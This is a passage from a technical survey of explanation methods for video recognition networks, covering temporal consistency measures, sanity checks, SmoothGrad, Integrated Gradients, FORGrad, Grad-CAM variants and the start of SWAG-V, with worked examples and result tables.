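Integrated Gradients did no better than random values, and the smallest and largest models both gave 50.0%. Layer-CAM did worse than random values, probably because it chose the first frame in 71.7% of COIN clips, while the annotated step often starts later. READ did best, though its lead over random values was modest.

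Despite the chance result, Integrated Gradients gave high ranks to frames that affected the prediction. Its faithfulness score for whole frames on COIN was 0.138, compared with −0.018 for random values. The network may recognize a procedure partly from frames outside the step, such as a shot of the tools. But MambaLRP and READ had higher faithfulness scores, 0.253 and 0.298, and also placed more importance within the step, so Integrated Gradients probably misses some of the evidence there.

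### Comparing neighbouring frames

A direct measure compares each frame's map with the next. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* does this for Grad-CAM maps of heart ultrasound, in sequences of five frames. Its consistency score is the average correlation between neighbouring maps:

C = (1 / (T − 1)) Σ corr(H_t, H_{t+1})

where H_t is the map of frame t. The study also measures how far the map's centre of mass moves, and how much the brightest 20% of one map overlaps with the brightest 20% of the next. The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that both regions share divided by the area that either covers. Two unrelated maps would have an IoU of about 0.11.

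The two scores can rank the maps differently by steadiness. The table compares the encoder bottleneck, before the network combines the frames, with the temporal bottleneck, after it does, for five gaps between frames.

| Gap between frames | Correlation, before combining | Correlation, after combining | IoU, before combining | IoU, after combining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.309 | 0.278 | 0.300 |
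| 4 | 0.087 | 0.192 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| 6 | 0.112 | 0.186 | 0.196 | 0.177 |
| 8 | 0.123 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.267 | 0.279 | 0.206 |

The temporal bottleneck has the higher correlation at every gap between frames, but the higher IoU only for neighbouring frames. Not all the IoU differences were statistically significant. Still, which layer appears more consistent depends on whether the comparison uses the whole map or only its brightest part.

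Both scores compare the same pixel positions across frames, so they fall when the heart moves. According to the study, its measures cannot distinguish an unstable explanation from real changes in the network's features.

Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, used similar measures for networks that detect deepfakes. They turned each map into a mask with only highlighted and unhighlighted pixels. They describe their Temporal Consistency Score as the proportion of frames in which regions stay highlighted, but the printed formula is

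TCS = (1 / N) Σ (highlighted pixels in frame i) / (W × H)

This score is the average share of the picture that the mask covers. A mask over the whole picture scores 1, and a small mask scores near 0 even if it follows a mouth perfectly.

Mask size also affects the IoU. If two unrelated masks each cover a share p of the picture, their expected IoU is about p / (2 − p). On fake videos, the network that analysed motion had a TCS of 0.861 and an IoU of 0.763. Assuming the formula is what Solopova and colleagues computed, unrelated masks of that size would have an IoU of about 0.756, so the measured overlap is hardly above chance. The network that analysed single frames had a lower TCS, 0.431, and an IoU of 0.823. Chance would give only about 0.27 for masks of that size, so its maps really did stay in place. (They were maps of cropped faces, which removes much of the movement.)

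Solopova and colleagues also asked eight people to mark the regions that best revealed the fakes in 27 videos. The region most people chose was among the highlighted ones in 63% of cases for the single-frame network and 41% for the motion network. This comparison tests whether people and networks use the same clues. To find out whether flicker makes maps harder to read, researchers would need to show people steady and flickering maps and compare what viewers conclude about the network.

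### Contiguity

Scatter is easier to measure within a frame. Trędowicz and colleagues divided each clip into patches and selected the one-sixteenth with the highest attribution. They defined contiguity as the share of selected patches with at least one selected neighbour.

| Method | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random values | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
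| Layer-CAM | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| MambaLRP | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| READ | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Fixed map of the centre | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Integrated Gradients scores well above random, but its maps are clearly more scattered than those of the other methods, even though each patch combines 16 × 16 pixels. A pixel-level map could be even more scattered.

The definition does not specify whether the same patch in the next frame counts as a neighbour, but the score for random values suggests that it doesn't. If a sixteenth of the patches in a 14 × 14 grid are selected at random, the expected contiguity is 0.21 when only the four adjacent patches in the same frame count, and about 0.30 when the same patch in the frames before and after also counts. Contiguity therefore seems to measure only spatial grain, and a map could score 1 even if its compact blob jumped to a new place in every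 frame.

### Following the motion

Researchers who process video, for example to recolour it, have a measure that follows moving content. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018) defines it as a warping error. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* uses optical flow to align each frame with the next, then averages the squared differences:

E = Σ m(p) (V_t(p) − V_{t+1}(p + u))² / Σ m(p)

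Here V is the processed video, u is the flow at pixel p, and m is 0 where something hides the content in one of the frames and 1 elsewhere.

This error is above zero even for untouched footage. *Toward Accurate and Temporally Consistent Video Restoration from Raw Data* (2023) attributes this to natural changes in brightness and errors in the flow estimate, and corrects for them by subtracting the difference already present in the original frames.

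Attribution researchers don't seem to have adopted the warping error, and applying it to their maps would require changes. There is no correct map whose differences they could subtract. The error also depends on brightness, so dividing a map by 10 would make it look 100 times more consistent, and a black map would score zero, the best possible result. Sparse maps, which are mostly black, would also score better than they should.

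Correlating the aligned maps would remove the effect of brightness, but grainy maps would still be sensitive to small errors in the flow. Averaging the maps over small blocks before comparing them would reduce this sensitivity and show at what scale a map becomes steady. In the gymnast example, where 30% of the pixels on her are bright, an average over 8 × 8 pixels is about 0.30 ± 0.06 on her and 0.10 ± 0.04 on the wall. The blocks clearly separate her from the wall in every frame, even though the single pixels are unrelated from frame to frame.

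### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map that never changes, such as the same bright disc in the middle of every frame, is perfectly consistent at fixed pixels. The correlation between its frames is 1, and its centre never moves. But the disc contains no information about the network, so any consistency score needs a second test that such a map fails.

Randomization tests serve this purpose. Adebayo and colleagues brought them to image saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The researcher makes a map, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and makes another map for the same input. If the two maps look alike, the map can't depend much on what the network learned. In a related test, the researcher keeps the trained weights but makes the second map for a different class.

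Trędowicz and colleagues ran both tests on the middle-sized VideoMamba with Something-Something clips. The table gives the correlation between the original map and the new one, so lower is better.

| Method | Random weights | Second most likely class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed map of the centre | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 |
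| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 |

All four methods pass the test with random weights, and the fixed map fails it. The class test is less clear because the two most likely classes may depend on the same evidence. When Trędowicz and colleagues chose the other class at random, the correlation fell below 0.14 in absolute value for MambaLRP and below 0.06 for READ. Layer-CAM's correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.77 across all model sizes and datasets, so its maps show much the same regions whichever class they are meant to explain.

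Integrated Gradients had the lowest correlations in the table, but grainy maps pass both tests more easily. Two unrelated noise patterns have a correlation near zero, so a method that drew fresh noise each time would pass. Trędowicz and colleagues' random control scored 1.00 because its values stayed the same. To separate sensitivity to the weights from noise, the researcher can also use the trained weights to make two maps from inputs that differ by an invisible amount. If those two maps disagree, a low correlation after randomizing the weights is weak evidence that the map reflects what the network learned.

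## Averaging gradients and filtering the map

The simplest remedies for grain smooth the pixel gradient without changing the network. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average gradients over changes in pixel values, so they act on response frequency. FORGrad filters fine detail out of the gradient map, so it acts on map frequency.

### SmoothGrad

To make a SmoothGrad map, a program adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, calculates the gradient map of the noisy clip, repeats this n times and averages the results:

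SG(X) = (1/n) Σ G(X + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on photographs. Noise with a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values best balanced sharpness and structure, though the ideal level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies.

With enough copies, the result is the exact gradient of a smoothed score, the average of S over all nearby clips. Wróbel and colleagues use the same averaging in their method for image transformers and show that it amounts to a convolution with a smoothing kernel. The convolution runs over possible inputs, not across the picture, so SmoothGrad never mixes the values of neighbouring pixels in the map.

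The score S = |x1 − x2| from the discussion of gates shows why averaging reduces speckle. At (0.50, 0.49), the plain gradient is (+1, −1). With noise of σ = 0.1, x1 stays larger in only 53% of the noisy copies, so the average gradient is about (+0.06, −0.06). At a real edge like (0.9, 0.1), the noise almost never reverses the order, and the average stays at (+1, −1). Grain that comes from rough weights remains because it is the same in every copy.

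Averaging a limited number of copies also leaves some random error. In the example, each copy contributes +1 or −1, so an average of 50 copies has a random error of about 1/√50 = 0.14, which is larger than the expected value of 0.06. So if a program draws new noise for every clip, the same frame can have different speckle in two overlapping clips. Reusing the same noise for the same frame would remove that source of disagreement.

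### The noise level selects a frequency band

Differentiation multiplies the height of a wave with response frequency ω by 2πω, which exaggerates fast waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise has the opposite effect. The noise shifts each copy to a different point on the wave, and rises and falls partly cancel, which multiplies the height by exp(−2π²σ²ω²). The two effects together multiply it by

2πω · exp(−2π²σ²ω²)

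This factor is small for very slow waves, largest at ω = 1/(2πσ), and close to zero for very fast waves, so the operation is a band-pass filter. Mehrpanah and colleagues use this to explain why SmoothGrad maps depend so much on the noise level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the band centres on about 8 waves over that range at σ = 0.02, and on 1.6 waves at σ = 0.1.

Different noise levels can therefore rank the same pixels differently. Suppose S varies with pixel A as a wave of height 0.5 and frequency 1, and with pixel B as a wave of height 0.2 and frequency 4. The table gives the steepest possible slope for each pixel.

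| Noise level σ | Pixel A | Pixel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain gradient) | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.02 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

At 2% noise, B can look more important than A, but at 10% B almost disappears. Each map correctly describes the score smoothed at its own noise level. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people are tempted to adjust such settings until the explanation matches what they expect. With a video, someone may pick the noise level that makes the gymnast brightest, regardless of what the network depends on.

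Their rule for choosing the level removes that freedom. It selects the σ at which the filter's band best matches the range of response frequencies in the network, measured by cosine similarity. The rule uses SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that squares each gradient before averaging. For Gaussian noise, the similarity is proportional to

σ^(5/2) × (sum of the SmoothGrad-Squared map)

so a program can make maps at many noise levels and keep the one with the largest product. Mehrpanah and colleagues applied the rule to whole datasets, single images and single pixels. They define the "optimal" level as the one that extracts the most information about the network, whether or not a person would find that information relevant. They also propose SpectralLens, which averages the squared maps over noise levels from 0 to 1, at the cost of many more backward passes.

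The rule gives a consistent choice, but its theoretical basis is shaky. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a band-pass formula for the squared variant too, which gives fast waves almost no weight. But squaring removes the signs, so rises and falls can no longer cancel. The average squared slope of a pure wave of height a levels off at half of (2πωa)² as the noise grows. They acknowledge that their derivation assumes a linear response, which is a strong assumption for a deep network. On ImageNet, the noise level the rule chose for each image also gave a worse deletion score than the usual level, 0.187 against 0.157 (lower is better).

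### Noise across the frames of a clip

For video, one must also choose whether to add the same noise to every frame or independent noise to each. The gate S = ReLU(x2 − x1), for example, responds when a pixel brightens between two frames. Shared noise adds the same amount to both values, so their difference stays the same and the gate never switches. Independent noise changes the difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of √2 σ.

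| Pixel in frames 1 and 2 | Plain gradient | Shared noise | Independent noise, σ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.51 | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) | (−0.53, +0.53) |
| 0.50, 0.49 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.47, +0.47) |
| 0.20, 0.70 | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) | (−1.00, +1.00) |

The first two rows could be the same still wall with slightly different camera noise. Shared noise leaves the full jump in gradient between them, so it doesn't reduce flicker from this gate. Independent noise nearly removes the jump, but the wall then gets about half the gradient of a real change. Noise with correlation ρ between frames has an intermediate effect, because it adds noise with standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)) to the frame difference.

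In terms of the band-pass filter, shared noise removes fast responses to a pixel's overall brightness but leaves fast responses to its change over time. For the linear detector S = x2 − x1, neither kind of noise alters the gradient of (−1, +1), so SmoothGrad preserves the flicker that correctly shows such a detector.

Independent noise flickers like television static, adding changes between frames that ordinary footage does not contain. A network that is sensitive to motion may respond to these changes instead of the gymnast. Shared noise is more realistic because it stays in place, like dirt on the lens, but it preserves changes between frames only at fixed pixels. If the gymnast's hand moves five pixels, it lands on a different part of the noise pattern, so keeping the same noise on the hand would require moving the pattern with the optical flow.

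No one appears to have published a comparison of the two kinds of noise. In the surveillance experiment on I3D, Zhang and colleagues added SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients but did not specify which kind they used. Adding SmoothGrad ranked the anomaly's pixels higher but lowered faithfulness, steadiness, and the best overlap between the bright pixels and the anomaly, which fell from an IoU of 0.113 to 0.101. They averaged only five noisy copies, which leaves 1/√5, or 45%, of a single copy's random variation, so the result may understate what SmoothGrad can do.

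### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline input B, moves in a straight line to the clip X, and averages the gradient on the way. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the clip and the baseline:

IG(X) = (X − B) × ∫₀¹ G(B + α(X − B)) dα

Programs approximate the integral with an average over a few dozen evenly spaced steps. The slopes along the path add up to the total rise in the score, so the map's entries sum to S(X) − S(B).

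Averaging gradients captures the contribution of the patch that stops affecting S at half brightness. At full brightness, the patch's plain gradient is zero. On the path from black, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the brightness difference of 1 gives 0.5, the full amount the patch adds to the score.

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) describes sensitivity and implementation invariance as the main guarantees of the method, but neither limits grain or flicker. Sensitivity means that a feature gets a nonzero value if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the score changes. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same map.

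The maps stay grainy for at least two reasons. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review, notes that Integrated Gradients maps can still include noisy gradients from the saturated part of the path. The path from black also switches relatively few gates, because darkening the whole clip in proportion never changes which of two pixels is brighter. For S = |x1 − x2| at (0.50, 0.49), for example, the gradient is (+1, −1) at every step and the result is (+0.50, −0.49). In a rectifier network without added constants, where black is the value zero, no gate switches on this path, so Integrated Gradients equals the plain gradient times the input and keeps all of the gradient's grain. Real networks have constants, so some gates do switch, but the limited switching helps explain why the gymnast maps were still scattered.

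Mehrpanah and colleagues compared versions with and without the final multiplication on ImageNet. The multiplied maps looked better but had a worse deletion score, 0.204 against 0.182.

**GradientSHAP** is related to Integrated Gradients but needs less computation. It picks random points on paths from one or more baselines to the clip, multiplies the gradient at each point by the difference between the clip and that baseline, and averages the results. This is meant to approximate Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Zhang and colleagues found that GradientSHAP scored similarly to Integrated Gradients in about a fifth of the time.

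### Choosing a baseline for a clip

The baseline defines what counts as absent information. For an image, it is usually a black picture or a blurred copy. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) describes a variant, Blur Integrated Gradients, that uses a Gaussian blur instead of black. For a clip, the baseline can also be one frame repeated throughout, which keeps a picture but removes the motion.

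For the change detector S = x2 − x1 and a pixel that goes from 0.6 to 0.8, the gradient is (−1, +1) at every point on every path, so only the baseline causes the differences in the table.

| Baseline | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black (0, 0) | −0.6 | +0.8 | 0.2 |
| First frame frozen (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second frame frozen (0.8, 0.8) | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average frame repeated (0.7, 0.7) | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

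All four sums equal the rise in the score, since S is zero for every baseline here. The black baseline gives two large values of opposite sign that nearly cancel, while the average frame gives two small values of the same sign. A map of absolute values would therefore look much brighter with the black baseline, even though the pixel adds only 0.2 to the score. The frozen baselines always give the frame they repeat a value of zero. With the first frame frozen, frame 1 would stay dark in every clip, even if the network depended on it heavily.

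Using a frozen frame as the baseline hides evidence that does not move. Suppose the score S is 8 for a gymnastics clip, 7 for its first frame repeated 16 times, and 0 for a black clip. With the frozen baseline, the map distributes only the 1-point difference between the first two scores. Any part of the gym wall that looks the same throughout the clip gets exactly zero, even though the wall may be the main reason the frozen clip scores 7. This matters because many video networks rely heavily on appearance.

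One way to show both parts is to run the path in two stages, from black to the frozen clip and then from the frozen clip to the real one. In this example, the map for the first stage would sum to 7 and the map for the second to 1. The split still depends on which frame the program freezes.

A baseline blurred only within each frame has a different weakness. A blurred gymnast still moves, so the map leaves out part of the credit for motion. Zhang and colleagues tried black and blurred baselines on the surveillance clips and kept the blurred one because its maps were better. Their blur was 9 pixels wide in frames of 158 × 237 pixels, so a car would probably remain visible in the baseline.

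### FORGrad

FORGrad, a filter from Muzellec and colleagues, removes high frequencies that pooling and striding can add to the gradient. It splits the gradient map into waves with a Fourier transform, deletes those above a cut-off frequency, and turns the rest back into a map. For methods that build on the gradient, such as Integrated Gradients, FORGrad filters the gradient before the method computes the attribution map.

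Muzellec and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method. They tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images, selected the one with the highest average faithfulness (the insertion score minus the deletion score), and tested it on 1,280 other images. For the gradient times the input on ResNet50, the best setting was 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering. A row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 full waves, so the scale probably counts positive and negative frequencies together. If so, the filter kept only waves at least 45 pixels long. At a setting of 5, the map became too diffuse to interpret.

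The table shows faithfulness before and after filtering. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network and ViT is an image transformer. RISE hides random parts of the image and reruns the network, so it has no gradient to filter.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
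| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

On ResNet50, the filtered plain gradient scored higher than unfiltered SmoothGrad. It took 0.89 seconds for 100 images, compared with 46.6 seconds for SmoothGrad and 626 for RISE. The gains for the transformer were mostly small. Integrated Gradients scored lower with the filter on ConvNeXt. Because leaving the gradient unfiltered was one of the options when the cut-off was selected, this drop shows that the selected cut-off does not always generalize to new images.

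Filtering the gradient generally worked better than filtering the finished map. Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 scored 0.26 with map filtering and 0.31 with gradient filtering. The plain gradient scored 0.28 either way, though the two methods treat checkerboard patterns differently. Where neighbouring entries alternate between +1 and −1, filtering the signed gradient removes the pattern, whereas filtering the absolute values leaves an even grey.

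The size of the gain depends on the test. When Muzellec and colleagues filled missing pixels with random noise instead of zeros, the gains on ResNet50 were small, from 0.06 to 0.07 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.18 to 0.21 for SmoothGrad. Another measure, which hides random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the score with the map, barely changed. They attribute this to the measure's bias toward high frequencies, because random scattered maps scored 0.31 and random smooth ones 0.14.

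Møller and colleagues later retested the filter and found smaller gains:

| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered | Unfiltered, ResNet50 in the detailed results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.294 | 0.308 | 0.396 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.389 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.407 | 0.397 |

They label the comparison as ResNet50, but its unfiltered scores match their averages over four networks. If the filtered scores are also averages, the filter raised scores by 0.011 to 0.033. If they are for ResNet50 alone, it raised the Integrated Gradients score by 0.010 and lowered the other two. Either way, the improvement is well below the 0.07 to 0.10 seen in the original tests for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on ResNet50.

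### A cut-off in time

FORGrad filters only along height and width. Filtering a clip along the time axis too would reduce flicker but also remove correct signals about motion.

In a 16-frame clip, temporal frequencies run from zero, for a value that never changes, to eight cycles per clip, for a value that alternates every frame. Suppose a change detector gives a pixel a gradient of −1 in one frame, +1 in the next and zero in the others. A filter that keeps frequencies up to four cycles per clip preserves 25% of this signal's power, and one that keeps frequencies up to two cycles preserves 5%. A gradient that is equal in all frames passes through both filters unchanged. Heavy filtering in time therefore makes the network seem to rely more on static appearance than it does.

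A cut-off also doesn't separate motion from the patterns that the layers create. A pattern that repeats every two frames has eight cycles per clip, so either filter removes it. Halving the time axis three times can create a pattern that repeats every eight frames, or two cycles per clip. Both filters keep the slowest part of that pattern but delete most of the response to a quick movement.

Filtering at fixed pixels also smears moving content. If a bright spot in the map follows a hand that moves five pixels per frame, averaging over three frames replaces it with three fainter spots in a row. Filtering along the optical flow would avoid this where the flow estimate is accurate. FORGrad's way of choosing a cut-off does not solve the problem, because it relies on insertion and deletion, which replace pixels without testing motion separately. A better criterion for video would include clips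 with frozen frames and check whether the filtered gradient still predicts the resulting fall in S.

### Running time on video

Zhang and colleagues timed their methods on 20-frame clips. The table gives the time for one clip.

| Method | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5 s |
| GradientSHAP | 2.0 s |
| LIME | 3.2 s |
| Occlusion, large windows | 7.9 s |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 10.7 s |
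| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, 5 copies | 55.7 s |
| Occlusion, small windows | 10 min 23 s |

The combined method takes as long as it does because it requires 150 gradient calculations per clip, 30 for each of five noisy copies. With the 50 copies that Smilkov and colleagues found sufficient for images, it would take about nine minutes per clip. A ten-second video at 25 frames per second contains 231 overlapping 20-frame clips, so sliding the window across it would take more than three and a half hours even with five copies. A Fourier filter adds almost nothing to these times.

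### Whether smoothness is evidence

A low-pass filter turns any noise, even the gradient map of a network with random weights, into soft patches, so a viewer can't tell from a map's smoothness whether the network learned anything. If FORGrad's setting of 10 keeps a 10 × 10 block of frequencies, a map of 224 × 224 pixels has about 100 independent values left instead of 50,176. The correlation between two unrelated noise maps then typically has a magnitude of about 0.1 instead of 0.004, so chance resemblances are more common.

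Muzellec and colleagues ran two controls to test this objection. Random maps that each contained a single smooth blob had an average faithfulness of −0.018, compared with 0.041 for the same values scattered over the image and 0.189 for the plain gradient. Smoothness alone therefore does not produce a high score. But filtering could still raise the score of a map that already has somewhat more bright pixels on the object, because it joins those pixels into a region and insertion tests give higher scores to connected regions.

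They also ran the randomization test on the weights. Filtering did not change which methods passed, so FORGrad neither hides nor creates a dependence on the weights.

SmoothGrad needs a different check, because averaging shrinks the random variation but the display then rescales whatever remains to full brightness. The strength of the averaged map before rescaling shows how much the maps from the noisy copies agree. If the average of 50 maps is only about 14% as strong as a typical single map, the maps have almost nothing in common, and the picture is mostly leftover noise.

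A map can also score well on faithfulness without being smooth. Møller and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients scored 0.456 on an image transformer, second only to their own method. RISE and Grad-CAM++, which both produce smoother maps, scored 0.336 and 0.254. But Møller and colleagues describe the Integrated Gradients maps as hard for users to interpret.

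## Coarser units: activation maps and superpixels

SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and FORGrad still give every pixel its own value. Other methods produce a readable map by scoring larger units. An activation map scores the cells of a late layer's small grid, and a superpixel method scores patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In both cases, part of the smoothness comes from the size of the unit and is not evidence about the network.

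### Grad-CAM on a 3D network

Take a late convolutional layer with K channels, each a grid of T′ × H′ × W′ values. Let A_k(p) be the activation of channel k at position p, and N the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, which is the gradient of the class score S averaged over all positions in space and time:

α_k = (1/N) Σ_p ∂S/∂A_k(p)

It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

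M(p) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(p))

The last step stretches M to the size of the clip by interpolating between its cells. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020) does this for the last 3D layer of R(2+1)D, enlarging the map in space and time.

The map has little fine-grained noise because the backward pass stops at the late layer, so the gradient doesn't pass through the gates, pooling steps and strides between that layer and the pixels.

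Averaging over time can remove evidence about order, though. Suppose the layer has two time slices and one channel responds to a hand near a shelf. For the class "putting something on a shelf", this response raises S late in the clip and lowers it early on. If the channel's gradients are −1 in the first slice and +1 in the second, they average to a weight of zero, and the channel disappears from the map. The version in *Interpreting video features* would keep the channel because it uses a separate weight for each time step.

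### Saliency Tubes

Grad-CAM generalizes an older method, Class Activation Maps (CAM), which *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes as limited to networks that average their last features over all positions before classifying. CAM needs no gradients, because it uses the classifier's own weights. Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Tubes*, brought this idea to 3D networks. In a network with one linear layer after the average, the score is

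S = b + Σ_k w_k · (1/N) Σ_p A_k(p)

where w_k is the class's weight for channel k and b is a constant. The derivative of S with respect to A_k(p) is w_k/N at every position, so Grad-CAM's average is also w_k/N. On such a network, the two methods weight the channels identically up to a constant factor, which disappears when the program rescales the map for display. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2022), in *SWAG-V*, tested both on R(2+1)D and got the same scores to three decimals, 0.118 for deletion and 0.447 for insertion.

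The methods can still differ on channels that count against the class. Saliency Tubes drops every channel whose weight is below a threshold, while Grad-CAM keeps negative weights and rectifies the total. Suppose two channels have weights +1 and −1, and both have an activation of 0.8 at some position. Grad-CAM gives 0 there because the two contributions cancel. Saliency Tubes, with a threshold between 0 and 1, drops the negative channel and gives 0.8.

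Before rectification and thresholding, the cells of the map Σ_k (w_k/N) A_k(p) add up to S − b, so the map describes the network's last step exactly. It shows much less exactly which pixels contributed, because each cell responds to a larger part of the clip than the rectangle it covers after enlargement. Part of the value of a bright cell over the gymnast may come from the wall beside her.

Stergiou and colleagues support the method only with example videos. In a clip of someone opening a kitchen door, the map stays bright where the door was, even after it has left the picture. They conclude that the network responds to the area of the motion. Stretching a few time slices over 16 frames could produce the same effect.

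A follow-up, *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation* (2019), describes another weakness. Activation maps highlight the same region for visually similar classes because those classes share most of their active channels. The paper traces a class back through earlier layers to find the few features that set it apart.

### One time slice for sixteen frames

Uchiyama and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on versions of R3D and R(2+1)D whose last layer has only 1 × 4 × 4 cells (time × height × width) for a clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels. Each cell covers 28 × 28 pixels in all 16 frames. Because there is only one time slice, enlarging the map can't interpolate over time and copies the same picture to every frame.

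The correlation between neighbouring frames of this map is therefore exactly 1 for every clip, even if the clip is pure noise or the network has random weights. The network's layout guarantees this consistency, so it isn't evidence about what the network follows. If the gymnast moves across the picture, the map can't move with her. Grad-CAM does better than the plain gradient on Lin and colleagues' consistency measure, but that doesn't show that its maps follow anyone either.

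The frozen map still does well on the usual tests. The table gives Uchiyama and colleagues' results on UCF101. The pointing game results cover only the part of the dataset that has bounding boxes.

| | Grad-CAM, R3D | SmoothGrad, R3D | Grad-CAM, R(2+1)D | SmoothGrad, R(2+1)D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.206 | 0.058 | 0.245 | 0.056 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.632 | 0.357 | 0.674 | 0.275 |
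| Pointing game | 65.1% | 67.6% | 65.8% | 61.8% |
| Time per map | 0.021 s | 2.256 s | not reported | not reported |

In the pointing game, a brightest point that stays fixed across frames lands near the person about as often as SmoothGrad's brightest point, which can move in every frame. Sixteen consecutive frames last about two thirds of a second at 25 frames per second, and many people hardly move in that time, so the test does little to reward a map for following the motion.

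Two time slices don't solve the problem. Hartley and colleagues report that the last layer of R(2+1)D is 7 × 7 × 2 and that of C3D is 14 × 14 × 2 (height, width and time). If the gymnast is on the left in the first slice and on the right in the second, interpolation fades one map into the other. Halfway through the clip, the interpolated map has two dim spots at the sides and nothing in the middle, where she is.

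The way an activation map is displayed can hide whether it moves between frames. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) introduces a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positive gradients separately at each position, and shows its C3D results by multiplying the enlarged map with the clip. The product moves even if the map does not, because the clip itself moves.

Sliding the clip window one frame at a time and showing each window's map on its middle frame can recover some detail in time, although each map would still describe a whole window. At 0.021 seconds per map, the 235 windows of a ten-second video would take about five seconds.

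### Networks and layers that keep more time steps

The number of time slices depends on the network. *Visual explanation for video recognition*, a blog post, applies Grad-CAM to a 3D ResNet-50 that never shrinks the time axis, so its last layer has 7 × 7 positions in each of 16 time steps. From example clips, the post concludes that the network has mostly learned to follow the object of interest. The maps can change between time steps, but a bright cell at step 7 doesn't prove that frame 7 mattered, because after 15 layers with temporal filters of width 3, every step can depend on all 16 frames.

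Grad-CAM also works on recurrent networks. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* takes the maps from the image network that processes each frame before the LSTM, which gives one map per frame.

**Layer-CAM** is another way to get finer maps. It replaces a channel's average gradient with the positive part of the gradient at each position, so a channel can contribute to the map at one position and not at another. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues use it to make coarse and fine maps from several layers of an image network, then merge them. In R(2+1)D, a Layer-CAM map from the second group of layers could follow motion, since those layers still have all 16 time steps. But its gradient would have passed back through most of the gates and strides that cause grain and flicker.

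There seems to be little evidence on Layer-CAM for video beyond Trędowicz and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, Layer-CAM strongly favoured the first frame, even though VideoMamba keeps a separate set of patches for each frame. The method can therefore give every frame a value without identifying the right frames.

A readable map can also disappoint for reasons unrelated to resolution. In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM to Video Swin, a video transformer, for the class "playing tennis". In one clip the map highlighted the moving rackets, and in another it highlighted the court and ignored the players. They count the second case as a limitation of the method. But many video networks rely heavily on the scene, so the map may correctly show that the network recognizes tennis by the court. Covering the court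 and rerunning the network would help test this.

### SWAG-V step by step

SWAG-V, short for Superpixels Weighted by Average Gradient for Video, starts from pixel gradients and lets the picture decide which pixels to combine. It has three steps:

1. Calculate a gradient for every pixel of every frame with guided backpropagation, the variant that discards negative gradients at each rectifier.
2. Divide the clip into superpixels that extend over height, width and time.
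3. Average the gradients within each superpixel and give that average to all its pixels.

The second step uses SLIC, a clustering program that starts from a regular grid of centres and assigns each pixel to a nearby centre with a small distance

D = √((d_c/w_c)² + (d_s/w_s)² + (d_g/w_g)²)

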